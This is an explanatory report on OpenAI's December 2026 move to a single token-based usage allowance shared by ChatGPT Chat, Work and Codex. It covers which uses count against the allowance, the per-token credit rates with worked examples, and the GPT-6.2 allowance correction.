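# The shared usage allowance for ChatGPT and Codex, December 2026

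## Chat, Work and Codex, and the plan to merge their limits

ChatGPT is an AI assistant from the American company OpenAI. Anyone can use it for free, and a paid subscription buys more use of OpenAI's stronger models. Through November 2026, OpenAI set separate limits for ordinary conversations and for the longer jobs that subscribers hand to ChatGPT's agents, which are programs that carry out many steps on their own. In early November, OpenAI announced that from December it would put both under a single allowance on three of its plans. It sells two of these, Plus and Pro, to individuals, and the third, Business, to companies and teams. Pro has three versions, which cost from $100 to $500 a month, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. The change is part of a larger redesign that merges Chat and Work, two modes of ChatGPT, into one.

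### What subscribers use each product for

Chat is what most people mean by ChatGPT. The user types a question and the model replies in the same conversation. OpenAI's guide to the three products, *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, recommends Chat for questions, searches, brainstorming and quick help. Subscribers can choose how much the model reasons, meaning how much intermediate working it produces before replying. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, the choices on Business are Instant (the fast option), Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. Pro here is a model option, which Business subscribers can use without a Pro plan.

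Work is newer, and OpenAI announced its launch on 9 July in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). The announcement describes an agent that gathers information from a user's apps and files and turns it into a finished spreadsheet, slide deck, document or web app. Work can spend hours on a project by splitting it into smaller steps. One of OpenAI's examples is a month-end budget analysis. In another, Work turns customer research into a campaign brief and then produces marketing material for several markets. The user can follow progress, change direction midway and approve important actions. Users can also schedule a task to repeat, such as updating a meeting agenda every week from new Slack messages.

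Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. Developers use it to write and debug code, run tests and review changes in the ChatGPT desktop app, a terminal or a code editor. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company added Codex Cloud on 29 September 2026. Codex Cloud runs coding tasks on OpenAI's computers, so a subscriber can start a task from a phone and let it continue with their laptop closed.

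Work and Codex overlap considerably. OpenAI built Work on Codex technology, and when it launched Work, it reported that more than 5 million people used Codex every week, over 1 million of them for something other than software development. BYU-Idaho's *Chat, Work, and Codex* (2026), a guide from August, gives a workable rule for choosing between the three: Chat for a quick question or short draft, Work for a document or presentation that takes several steps, and Codex for real code. It also advised people who were unsure to stay on the web or the phone, where they could not open Codex, "the most expensive tool", by accident. That advice is now out of date because of Codex Cloud.

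### Models, tokens, limits and resets

A model is the trained system that produces the answers. ChatGPT offers several, which differ in ability and in how fast they use up an allowance. Paying subscribers can select models including Astra and Sol, both from OpenAI's GPT-6 family. OpenAI recommends the current version of Astra for complex coding and professional work.

A token is a small unit of text or other data, often a short word or part of a longer one. *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, the OpenAI Help Center article that sets out the December change, defines tokens as the units of information that a model "processes and generates". This includes both the material in a request and the reply.

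A limit is the most that a subscriber can use within some period, and a reset is when used allowance becomes available again. For example, around June 2026, Plus subscribers could send 160 messages every three hours in Chat with GPT-5.5, then the main model in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI. After 160 messages, ChatGPT switched the conversation to a smaller version of the model until the limit reset. Two limits can also apply at the same time. Plus subscribers have had both a five-hour limit and a weekly limit on Work and Codex since August 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*.

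### The arrangement before December

Work and Codex have shared one allowance since Work launched in July. The Decoder reported at the time that the allowance also covered ChatGPT for Excel and Workspace Agents, and OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* listed the same products in late October. OpenAI had already moved away from counting messages for these products. Each task's usage depended on the model, the size of the task and the amount of reasoning, and OpenAI warned Business customers that a fixed number of messages was not a reliable guide to how much of their allowance remained.

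Chat was not part of this shared allowance. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*, noted that a subscriber could use up the Codex allowance while building an app, then switch to Chat and work through complex questions with a reasoning model. The December change removes that fallback, because Chat will draw on the shared allowance at every setting above Instant. Little else changes for someone who mostly uses Work or Codex, since they already share an allowance that depends on the amount of work done.

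Subscribers' Chat limits before the change are hard to establish. OpenAI's last published numbers come from different months. Those for Plus are on its help page on GPT-5.5, and those for the Pro option on Business are on its page on Business limits as it stood on 21 November. *Your ChatGPT usage limit, tracked live*, by tokenkarma, an independent maker of usage-tracking software, repeats OpenAI's GPT-5.5 figures for the Pro plan and for reasoning on Business. The weekly figure for reasoning on Plus comes from BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*, from August 2025. These figures call the reasoning option "Thinking", the name OpenAI used before splitting it into Medium, High and Extra High.

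| Plan | Last published limit in Chat | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | 160 messages every three hours | About June 2026 | OpenAI |
| Plus | 3,000 Thinking messages a week | August 2025 | BGR |
| Pro | No fixed number: unlimited, subject to guardrails against abuse | About June 2026 | tokenkarma |
| Business | 3,000 Thinking messages a week | About June 2026 | tokenkarma |
| Business, Standard seat | 15 messages a month with the Pro option | 21 November 2026 | OpenAI |
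| Business, Premium seat | 50 messages a week with the Pro option | 21 November 2026 | OpenAI |

For most Plus subscribers, reasoning in Chat was effectively unlimited. The limit of 3,000 messages a week works out to about 430 a day, and few people could type that many. A request to analyse a long report counted as one message, just as a one-line question did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the limit from 200 just after the release of GPT-5, and the higher limit still applied to Plus under GPT-5.5.

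OpenAI seems to have stopped publishing such numbers when GPT-5.6 replaced GPT-5.5 in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that limits depend on the plan, the model and, for organisations, the workspace settings, and that ChatGPT may continue with another model after a subscriber reaches a Thinking limit. Around August, a Plus subscriber asked on OpenAI's community forum, in the thread *How are High Thinking limits calculated on ChatGPT Plus?*, roughly how many prompts the High setting allowed and whether the wait afterwards lasted hours, a day or a week. The only official information in the replies was that ChatGPT shows the reset time when one is available. *ChatGPT Limits 2026*, a comparison of the plans by the software vendor AI Toolbox, lists Medium, High and Extra High on the Business plan as "allowance not published".

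Keverenge noted that OpenAI has not disclosed how large the shared allowance will be. There is also no current figure for reasoning in Chat, so subscribers cannot compare what they will give up in December with what they will get.

### From the Help Center article to the first release

OpenAI's release notes for October do not mention the merger, although an entry dated 29 October records an increase in the Work and Codex allowance on several plans. The Help Center article was online by 2 November. OpenAI had edited it within the previous day, so a first version may well have gone up at the end of October. OpenAI wrote in it that ChatGPT and Codex would share one allowance on Plus, Pro and Business "starting in December", that usage would be measured in tokens, and that Instant would not draw on the allowance. The article's phrase "ChatGPT and Codex" omits Work because Work is to become part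 of the main ChatGPT experience.

OpenAI also emailed customers at the start of November to announce the merger, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI合并ChatGPT聊天与工作模式，重度用户或更快耗尽使用额度* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology site TechCrunch. The headline of TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'* suggests that complaints followed within days.

The release began about three weeks later. On Tuesday 24 November, Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's product lead, wrote on X that a small group of Pro subscribers was getting the combined Chat and Work experience first. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says heavy ChatGPT users may hit limits sooner*, an OpenAI spokesperson then told TechCrunch that most users should not face more frequent resets, but that a small fraction of the heaviest users might reach their limits sooner. The early November copy of the Help Center article included the reassurance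 but not the warning.

On 25 November, Keverenge called the Help Center article new, though it was at least three weeks old. Keverenge also reported that OpenAI expected most users to hit their limits less often than they do today. In the Help Center article, OpenAI says only that it expects most users will not have to wait for a reset *more* often than they do now, which could mean no improvement.

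OpenAI planned the wider release for December but did not give an exact date. At the end of November, the merged interface was still being tested with selected Pro subscribers, according to a Hindi-language report by the Indian news site Jagran (2026). *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT Chat and Work Into One Usage Meter* (Faisal, 2026), dated 30 November, also described a small group of Pro subscribers and a broader release still to come. A day later, OpenAI was still instructing users to choose Chat or Work from a toggle and did not mention a merged version. As of 1 December, then, some Pro subscribers had the new interface, and nothing indicates that Plus or Business subscribers did. It is less clear whether the early Pro group was already on the shared allowance. Keverenge wrote that some users might see the changes before December while OpenAI gathered feedback, which is consistent with either possibility.

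### What the merged interface changes, and why OpenAI wants it

In the older interface, subscribers have to choose Chat or Work before starting a task, using a toggle on the desktop or a menu on a phone. The two modes have different abilities and different models. At the start of December, for example, subscribers could select GPT-6.2 Astra in Work, while OpenAI noted that regular Chat kept its existing model choices.

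The merger brings Work's abilities into the main conversation. A user could ask a question and then have ChatGPT build a presentation from the answer. 凤凰网科技 described the benefit as moving between everyday conversation and complex tasks without changing tabs.

The merger of interfaces that OpenAI announced covers only Chat and Work. Codex keeps its own view in the desktop app, which the user opens from a menu, and its history remains separate from ChatGPT's. The merger of limits will include Codex, so developers will still see ChatGPT and Codex as two products, but using one will reduce what is left for the other.

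In May 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company would "merge ChatGPT and Codex into one unified agentic experience for all", according to Digital Applied (2026), a business blog that cites Wired's account of the memo. ("Agentic" software acts on a user's behalf as well as answering questions.) Two months later the Codex app became part of the new ChatGPT desktop app, and OpenAI called the launch of Work the first step towards a ChatGPT that helps people carry out their ideas as well as answering their questions. The December plan only partly achieves the merger Brockman described, since Codex keeps its own interface.

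These are reasons for a single interface. OpenAI itself gave hardly any reason for a single allowance. In its Help Center article, it links the new allowance to the arrival of Work's abilities in the main ChatGPT experience but doesn't explain further. The practical link is probably convenience. If one conversation can pass from a question to a two-hour task and back, separate limits would force OpenAI to decide, message by message, which limit applies, and users would have trouble predicting the result. A single allowance of any size would avoid this problem, so convenience has no bearing on how much use subscribers should get.

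Cost is the other likely motive. 凤凰网科技 pointed to rising infrastructure bills and strained computing capacity across the AI industry, though this was its own commentary and not attributed to OpenAI. It also reported that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had put its assistant Claude and its workplace product Cowork into one interface in September. Anthropic's move makes it more plausible that OpenAI had ordinary product reasons for combining Chat and Work, but it is weak evidence against the cost explanation because Anthropic faces the same pressure on computing capacity.

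### Which plans the change covers

In its Help Center article, OpenAI named only Plus, Pro and Business for the shared allowance. It did not mention Free, the low-cost Go plan, Enterprise for large organisations or Edu for universities and schools, so it neither announced a shared allowance for those plans nor ruled one out. OpenAI's other publications show that those plans started from a different position.

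Free and Go users can send everyday text messages in Chat without a fixed limit, subject to safeguards against abuse. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced this for Free users in August, along with a Think button for harder questions. Both plans include Codex but not Codex Cloud. Free users can also use Work to a limited extent, but only in the desktop app, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT*. Chat on these plans offers much less reasoning than on Plus or Pro, so there would be less Chat reasoning to bring under a shared allowance.

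Enterprise and Edu also differ in that the organisation manages the spending. Administrators can set a default limit for a whole workspace, adjust it for groups or individuals, and review requests for more credits, which are extra usage the organisation buys. Under some Enterprise agreements, OpenAI charges for Codex by the token in US dollars instead of credits. An employee covered by such an agreement who runs short has to ask a workspace administrator about the budget, their own limit and when each resets.

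## What counts against the shared allowance

In the article announcing the shared allowance, OpenAI names only one exception, Instant, and does not list everything that counts. The best guide for features such as image generation and voice is what OpenAI wrote about the older limits, mostly in October, but the merger could change some of those rules.

It is also unclear when the new rule takes effect for a given subscriber. According to TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*, published on 1 December, a single allowance already covered ChatGPT and Codex on all three plans. Four days later, OpenAI's guide to using Astra in Work and Codex still described Chat's limits as separate. OpenAI may not have updated the guide, or the change may have reached only some accounts.

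| Use | Does it draw on the shared allowance? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | No | Stated by OpenAI |
| Chat at Medium, High or Extra High | Yes | Reported by Keverenge, implied by OpenAI |
| Chat with the Pro option | Unclear; it had separate message limits before the merger | Not stated |
| Auto | Probably only when ChatGPT chooses to reason | Not stated |
| Work tasks | Yes | Stated by OpenAI |
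| Codex on the desktop | Yes | Stated by OpenAI |
| Codex Cloud | Yes | Stated by OpenAI |
| Deep research | Probably | Reported by Keverenge, not stated by OpenAI |
| Image generation | Not before the merger | Stated by OpenAI in October, no update since |
| Voice in Chat | Not before the merger | Stated by OpenAI in October, no update since |
| Tasks started by voice in Work or Codex | Yes | Stated by OpenAI |
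| File uploads | Not before the merger, though reading the file can | Upload limits stated by OpenAI in October |
| Dots | No, as of 29 October | Stated by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux |

### The Instant exemption

OpenAI writes in its Help Center article that Instant chat "will not draw from your usage", so an Instant reply of any length uses none of the allowance.

Exempting Instant from the shared allowance would not by itself make it unlimited, since OpenAI could still cap the number of messages. The promise of unlimited use comes from two other statements. At the start of November, OpenAI notified customers that their current plan included unlimited use of Instant, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布额度新规* (2026). A spokesperson later told TechCrunch the same thing and added that Instant would still work after a subscriber had used up the allowance, according to Sunil's *ChatGPT users may hit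 limits sooner as OpenAI merges Chat and Work* (2026). The words "current plan" suggest that Instant was already unlimited in November and that the merger only preserves this benefit.

OpenAI applies abuse guardrails to any unlimited access on Pro. Its terms forbid Pro subscribers to share their login, resell access or extract data automatically, and it may restrict accounts that do. OpenAI's statements about Instant on Plus and Business don't mention guardrails, but those plans probably have them too, since OpenAI applies safeguards to everyday messages on Free and Go. Someone typing questions by hand is unlikely to notice these limits.

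According to OpenAI's release notes, paid plans have used GPT-6 Sol for Instant, Medium, High and Extra High since OpenAI introduced GPT-6 to Chat on 7 October. The exemption for Instant therefore depends on the setting, not the model. Instant can also produce diagrams, side-by-side comparisons and small interactive tools such as calculators, and OpenAI has not announced a charge for any of these.

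### Reasoning in Chat

OpenAI does not name the reasoning levels that will draw on the allowance, but it exempts only Instant, which strongly suggests that all of them will count. Keverenge and the Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *OpenAI将Chat、Work与Codex额度合并* (2026), both reported that reasoning in Chat would count.

It is less clear whether the Pro option, which runs on Astra, will count against the shared allowance. (Plus does not include this option in Chat.) The move to tokens suggests that its separate message limits will go, but OpenAI hasn't mentioned the Pro option specifically. This matters because a single Pro message could use a lot of tokens. Since 16 October, the option has been able to split a task among several agents working in parallel.

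Huxiu also reported that subscribers could at first keep using "ChatGPT Classic", apparently a version without the merged interface. Subscribers who use it probably won't keep a separate limit for reasoning, since OpenAI's announcement ties the shared allowance to the subscriber's plan and makes no exception for an older interface.

### How Auto could affect usage

Auto is the setting that lets ChatGPT choose the model for each request. OpenAI's Help Center article on the shared allowance does not mention Auto, and the company's October release notes do not list it among the Chat settings, which run from Instant to Extra High, with Pro above them. The account of Auto below is therefore an inference from the Instant exemption.

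When a subscriber doesn't choose how much ChatGPT should reason, ChatGPT decides whether to answer quickly or reason first. A quick answer is in effect an Instant reply, so it should not count against the allowance. A reasoned answer should count just as if the subscriber had selected Medium or High. Two questions that seem alike to the subscriber could therefore use different amounts of the allowance.

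Whether quick answers under Auto count against the allowance depends on what OpenAI means by "Instant chat". If it means any reply ChatGPT gives without extra reasoning, they don't count. If it means only conversations where the subscriber has selected Instant, they could. OpenAI also writes that usage depends on "the model you choose", but this doesn't resolve the question because ChatGPT makes the choice under Auto.

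Subscribers may not be able to see when ChatGPT switches to reasoning. They couldn't tell from the model name, at least on Business, where OpenAI labels everything from Instant to Extra High as "GPT-6". They could compare the remaining allowance before and after a message, but by then the message has already used some of it. OpenAI hasn't described any warning before a reply that uses more of the allowance.

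Users can prevent a switch by selecting Instant in the model picker before sending the message. Miller (2026), in *OpenAI Introduces Enhanced Model Picker for ChatGPT*, reported in June that paid users could do this on the web, iOS and Android. OpenAI has not published instructions for the merged interface, where the picker may look different, but its promise that people can continue with Instant after reaching their limit implies that they will have some way to select it.

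A change to Work's default presets can alter how much of the shared allowance a task uses, even if the subscriber has changed nothing. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that some Plus and Pro subscribers might see GPT-6.1 Terra at Medium in those presets instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at Light.

### Work, Codex and connected products

Work tasks count against the shared allowance. OpenAI warns that a task can use the allowance even if Work or Codex makes a mistake or doesn't finish it.

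Codex usage counts toward the shared allowance wherever the subscriber runs it. OpenAI said in October that model usage in Codex Cloud came out of the normal Codex limits, and the standard cloud computers carried no separate charge at launch. Cloud tasks may use more of the allowance than tasks on the subscriber's own machine. Building or editing a website with Codex's Sites feature also counts.

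OpenAI exempts a few background functions from the shared allowance. One is auto-review, in which a separate reviewer checks actions that would otherwise wait for the user's approval. The rest of the task still counts. Another is a test feature for Pro subscribers that predicts their next message in Codex. Generating the suggestion doesn't count during the test, but sending it counts as a normal message.

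Use of ChatGPT within other software can also count against the allowance. On Plus and Pro, this includes ChatGPT's features for Excel, Word and PowerPoint, according to OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*. Since 29 September, some Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to let participating apps from other companies use their ChatGPT allowance. Subscribers choose which apps may do so and set a limit for each. Connecting an app does not increase the allowance.

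### One conversation, step by step

If a Plus subscriber selects Instant in the merged ChatGPT and asks when the Suez Canal opened, the exchange does not count against the shared allowance.

The subscriber then asks how much time and fuel a container ship saves by using the canal on a voyage from Mumbai to Rotterdam, and whether the saving would still cover the canal toll if fuel prices halved. This needs several calculations, so they switch from Instant to High, and the allowance begins to fall with this second message. On Instant, ChatGPT would still have answered, perhaps less carefully, without using any of the allowance. On Auto, whether the message used the allowance would probably depend on whether ChatGPT used reasoning to answer it.

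Finally, the subscriber asks ChatGPT to turn the answer into a six-slide presentation. This is a Work task, so it draws on the allowance again. Switching from Chat to Work used to signal that a different limit applied, but the merged interface removes that signal.

If the subscriber selects Instant again before asking for the slides, ChatGPT might decline, produce a simple outline or start a Work task that counts against the allowance. OpenAI exempts "Instant chat", but building a presentation is more than chat, so the exemption may not cover the slides. A simple follow-up question in Instant after the presentation should not count, even in the same conversation.

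### Deep research, images, voice and uploads

Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches many sources and writes a detailed report. Keverenge gave it as an example of a demanding task that users would have less allowance for after hours of coding in Codex. This was a reporter's interpretation of the new rule, but it is plausible because deep research involves a lot of reading and reasoning. The older Business rules do not help much to confirm it, because under OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*, each seat has limits for "all advanced features", a group that includes deep research, reasoning models, image generation and voice.

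Image generation in ChatGPT had its own limits in October. OpenAI gave the example of a notice reading "50 images in the last day" and said that such limits did not apply to Codex. OpenAI hasn't announced that the merger will change this, so separate image limits probably remain. It is less certain how images made as part of a larger task are counted. Custom pictures that ChatGPT generates for a presentation, for example, might count towards the image limit, the shared allowance or both.

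Ordinary voice conversations in Chat had separate limits in October and did not use the Codex allowance. A task started by voice in Work or Codex on the desktop does use it, just as a typed request would. Work can continue an unfinished task in text after a voice call ends, so the allowance may keep falling after the user hangs up.

File uploads also had separate limits and reset periods. But tokens in the request count towards the shared allowance, so a long report should draw on it when ChatGPT reads the file with reasoning turned on. Asking about the same file in Instant should be exempt, though the file still counts towards the upload limit.

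### Dots

Dots are agents that keep working on a goal between conversations. Each runs on Astra and has its own cloud computer. OpenAI launched dots on 29 September for eligible Pro and Business Premium users, with a test version for Enterprise. It said at launch that using dots would not count towards plan allowances for the next month, and promised to publish terms for each plan after that.

OpenAI extended the arrangement in late October. *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) quotes a 29 October post in which Sottiaux wrote that a dot's usage would remain separate from the subscriber's "default usage". Sottiaux also said that OpenAI would continue to offer extended limits for dots "for now", so dots have their own limits, which could shrink.

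Sottiaux did not say how long dots would stay separate from the shared allowance, and the Help Center article that followed within days does not mention them. If OpenAI did count dots against the allowance, a dot could use up its owner's Codex and reasoning time overnight.

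## How tokens and models determine usage

A task uses more of the shared allowance when it takes more tokens or runs on a model whose tokens OpenAI counts more heavily. OpenAI gives no numbers for this in its Help Center article, but its published per-token credit rates for purchased extra usage show roughly how models and tasks compare.

### Why messages are a poor guide to usage

A language model does not retain earlier messages by itself, so ChatGPT sends it the earlier conversation again with each new message. Suppose that each question and its answer add 1,000 tokens. The model reprocesses 1,000 tokens before answering the second question and 49,000 before answering the fiftieth, for a total of about 1.2 million, although the whole conversation is only 50,000 tokens long. Software can slow this growth by summarising or dropping older material, but a message late in a long conversation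 still tends to use more tokens than the same message at the start of a new one.

Attached files have a similar effect. A 100-page report might contain 65,000 tokens, and each follow-up question may require the model to read some or all of it again. A ten-word question about the report can therefore use far more of the allowance than a page-long question with no attachment. The model's reasoning can also add several pages of tokens to a one-sentence answer, and the user never sees most of them.

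In Work and Codex, one instruction can start dozens of calls to the model. To fix a bug, for example, Codex might open a file, change a few lines, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. The model chooses each step in a new call, which includes the record of the earlier steps. In its account of GPT-5.6's efficiency, OpenAI said it had improved how the software that runs its agents handles "context bloat", tool use and repeated work.

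OpenAI explained in *Codex Pricing*, a page from May 2026, that a small script might use only a fraction of the allowance, while large codebases and long sessions would use "significantly more per message". It estimates that a Standard seat on Business allows between 15 and 150 messages in five hours with GPT-6 Sol, for tasks on the user's own computer, so one person's typical message may use ten times as much of the allowance as another's.

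### Input, cached input and output

OpenAI charges different rates for three kinds of token:

- **Input** is what the model reads, including the question, the earlier conversation, files and the results of any tools.
- **Cached input** is input that the model has processed recently, so that OpenAI can reuse stored results. It is usually the unchanged beginning of a conversation or coding session.
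- **Output** is what the model generates. OpenAI has no separate rate for reasoning, which counts as output.

As of 1 December, OpenAI's rate card listed these rates for general-purpose models in Work and Codex at standard speed. Specialised models for law, biology and cybersecurity have their own rates.

| Model | Input (credits per million tokens) | Cached input (credits per million tokens) | Output (credits per million tokens) |
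|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 200 | 10 | 1,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 50 | 2.5 | 250 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50 | 2.5 | 250 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 25 | 1.25 | 125 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 250 | 25 | 1,250 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.5 | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 10 | 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50 | 5 | 300 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5 | 0.5 | 30 |

On every GPT-6 model in the table, output costs five times as much as input. A model can process many input tokens at once but has to generate its output one token at a time, which takes more computing time. Cached input costs a twentieth of the input rate on both GPT-6.2 models, and Codex does not charge for storing material in the cache.

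To find the cost of a task, multiply each number of tokens by its rate, add the results and divide by a million:

**Credits = (input × input rate + cached input × cached input rate + output × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000**

"Input" in this formula means only the input that did not come from the cache. The University of Maryland (UMD) gives its staff and students an example based on the older GPT-5.5 rates, which were 125 credits per million tokens of uncached input, 12.5 for cached input and 750 for output. A Codex run reads 100,000 tokens, of which 80,000 are cached, and generates 5,000. The 20,000 uncached tokens use 2.5 credits, the cached tokens 1 credit and the output 3.75 credits, for a total of 7.25. Charging all 100,000 tokens at the full input rate and then adding the cached tokens again would give 17.25 credits, more than twice the correct total.

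The rate card applies to Business and to Enterprise and Edu workspaces that pay in credits. For Plus and Pro, OpenAI lists the Work and Codex rates in a separate guide to individual pricing. Those rates are probably the same as the rate card's. On 10 November, OpenAI still referred Plus and Pro subscribers to the ChatGPT rate card, and the rates it quoted them for Word, Excel and PowerPoint matched the Business rates.

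Some Enterprise customers pay in dollars instead, at rates OpenAI publishes that work out to 4 cents per credit. A million output tokens cost these customers $40 on GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 on GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI estimates that a typical Codex task on GPT-6.2 Sol takes 2 to 15 credits, which would be 8 to 60 cents at the same conversion.

### Two worked examples

The token counts below are illustrative. The first task is a short question that needs some reasoning. The model reads 2,000 uncached tokens and generates 3,000, most of them reasoning tokens. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the input uses 0.4 credits and the output uses 3.

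The second is a long coding task in which Codex calls the model 40 times. On average, the model reads 65,000 tokens per call, or 2.6 million in total. Only 100,000 of these are new, because each call mostly repeats what the model read in the previous one. The model generates 1,000 tokens per call, or 40,000 in total. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the task uses 20 credits for new input, 25 for cached input and 40 for output.

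| Illustrative task | Input | Cached input | Output | Credits on GPT-6.2 Astra | Credits on GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning question | 2,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 3.4 | 0.85 |
| Long coding task | 100,000 | 2,500,000 | 40,000 | 85 | 21.25 |

The coding task uses 25 times as many credits as the question on either model, though the user may have typed only one message for each. Without the cache, the task would use 560 credits on Astra instead of 85, because the full input rate would apply to all 2.6 million tokens. Caches generally expire after a while, so returning to a long session the next day may use more credits than carrying on immediately.

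Each of Astra's three rates is exactly four times Sol's, so Astra costs four times as much when both models use the same number of tokens, but they often use different numbers. For a small group of Enterprise customers who still pay by the message, OpenAI lists an average of about 9 credits for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra therefore costs a little over twice as much per message, perhaps because it needs fewer tokens for the same work or because people give it different work. A subscriber who switches from Astra to Sol will probably save less than the difference in rates implies, especially if Sol needs several attempts.

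### Reasoning effort and faster modes

The rate per token is the same at every reasoning level, but OpenAI notes on its dollar rate card that higher effort can raise the total cost because the model may use more tokens. If a higher setting increased the output for the short question above from 3,000 tokens to 12,000, the cost on GPT-6.2 Sol would rise from 0.85 credits to 3.1. Ultra, a setting that uses maximum reasoning, can also start additional agents, and every agent's tokens count.

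OpenAI charges customers who pay in credits a fixed 10 credits for a Chat message at Medium, High or Extra High, and 50 for one with the Pro option. Choosing Medium over High therefore saves them no credits, but once Chat usage is measured in tokens, that choice can affect how long the allowance lasts.

The fixed price is also high for short questions. At the Work and Codex rates, a message on GPT-6.2 Sol would have to generate about 40,000 tokens to use 10 credits. OpenAI has not published token rates for Chat under the shared allowance, but it already charges some Enterprise customers by the token in Chat, and its dollar rate card lists the same GPT-6.2 Sol rates for Chat as for Work and Codex. If OpenAI takes the same approach to the shared allowance, short questions will use very little of it, while a conversation about several long documents could use a lot.

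Instant is exempt from the shared allowance. In Business workspaces with automatic routing turned on, however, Instant may switch to Medium for a request that needs more reasoning, and OpenAI then charges credits for the message at the Medium rate. If the shared allowance works the same way, some messages sent with Instant selected will count toward it.

OpenAI prices faster modes, which make the model respond sooner in Work and Codex, by multiplying the model's standard rate by a fixed factor. The factor depends on whether the subscriber is using the plan's included allowance or purchased credits, according to OpenAI's explanation for Pro and its 7 November rate card.

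| Mode | Included allowance | Purchased credits |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2.5 times the standard rate | 2 times the standard rate |
| Ultrafast, on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 times the standard rate | 6 times the standard rate |

The factors describe how much usage a mode consumes, so Fast mode will not necessarily finish a task 2.5 times sooner. In Fast mode, the long coding task on Astra would take 170 purchased credits instead of 85. For GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Ultrafast uses credits at three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027, and at six times after that. Most subscribers cannot use Ultrafast, because Plus and the $100 version of Pro do not include it.

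In May, OpenAI estimated that a turn in which Codex generated an image used three to five times as much of the allowance as a similar turn without one, depending on the image's size and quality.

### How closely the allowance follows the credit rates

The rates above are for credits. OpenAI does not confirm that it uses the same rates to measure use of the included allowance, so the worked examples are only a rough guide to that use. A task that costs 85 credits does not necessarily use four times as much of the allowance as one that costs 21.25.

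Usage appears to count differently against the allowance than against credits. Fast and Ultrafast use the allowance at higher multiples than they use credits. OpenAI also said that its November promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol applied only to purchased credits, so the discount did not make the included allowance last longer.

In a rough check, OpenAI's message estimates closely match what an allowance based on credits would provide. On the per-message rate card for some Enterprise customers, the average message uses about 16 credits on GPT-6 Astra and 5 on GPT-6 Sol, so such an allowance would cover about 3.2 times as many messages with Sol. For a Standard Business seat, OpenAI estimates 5 to 45 messages in five hours with Astra and 15 to 150 with Sol, which is 3 to 3.3 times as many.

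The match is worse for GPT-5.6 Sol, which uses about 11 credits per message. Based on credit prices, it should allow about one and a half times as many messages as GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's estimate of 10 to 100 is at least twice Astra's. Credit rates seem to be a reasonable guide to which models use the allowance fastest, but not to the exact amounts.

### The GPT-6.2 correction

In late November, OpenAI changed how much of the allowance its two newest models used, without changing the plans or their prices. It had released the models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in Work and Codex on 17 November. At around 3 a.m. UTC on 25 November, it emailed Codex subscribers to say that some requests to the two models had "used less of your allowance than intended, including in Ultrafast mode" (quoted in Gupta, 2026, *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*). OpenAI added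 that subscribers might now reach their limits sooner, but that the price of their subscription would not change.

Gupta noted that the email contained no figures. Many reports nevertheless stated that subscribers would reach their limits "up to 40% faster", a phrase Barlow (2026) used in the headline of *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*. Both accounts are correct, because the figure came from a different statement. *OpenAI Admits GPT-6.2 Billing Error* (Faisal, 2026) attributes it to a post on X by Thibault Sottiaux, who wrote that "the same work will use more of your plan's usage allowance". Users would reach their limits 40% faster with Astra and 25% faster with Sol than in the previous week. The headlines said "up to" because the figure differed between the two models.

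The post probably appeared after Gupta's article, which was last updated on the afternoon of 25 November and described the email as OpenAI's only statement on the correction. Barlow's article followed just before noon UTC the next day. Faisal dates the post to "Wednesday, November 26", but the 26th was a Thursday, so either the date or the weekday is wrong.

Sottiaux also answered some questions the email left open. The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026) reported that most users had received the mistaken discount during the launch week and that OpenAI would not charge them for the difference. As an apology, OpenAI gave Go, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers one extra reset. They could save it for later, according to 杨's *OpenAI 计费出错，Astra 消耗速度加快 40%、Sol 加快 25%* (2026). Business subscribers also received Fast mode at no extra cost until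 31 December. The correction did not affect other models.

#### What "40% faster" means

If each task uses *k* times as much of the allowance as before, the same allowance covers 1/*k* as many tasks. "40% faster" most naturally means that Astra now uses the allowance at 1.4 times the earlier rate, so *k* is 1.4. For Sol, *k* is 1.25.

| Model | *k* | Tasks covered, compared with launch week | An allowance that lasted seven days now lasts |
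|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 71% | 5 days |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.25 | 80% | 5.6 days |

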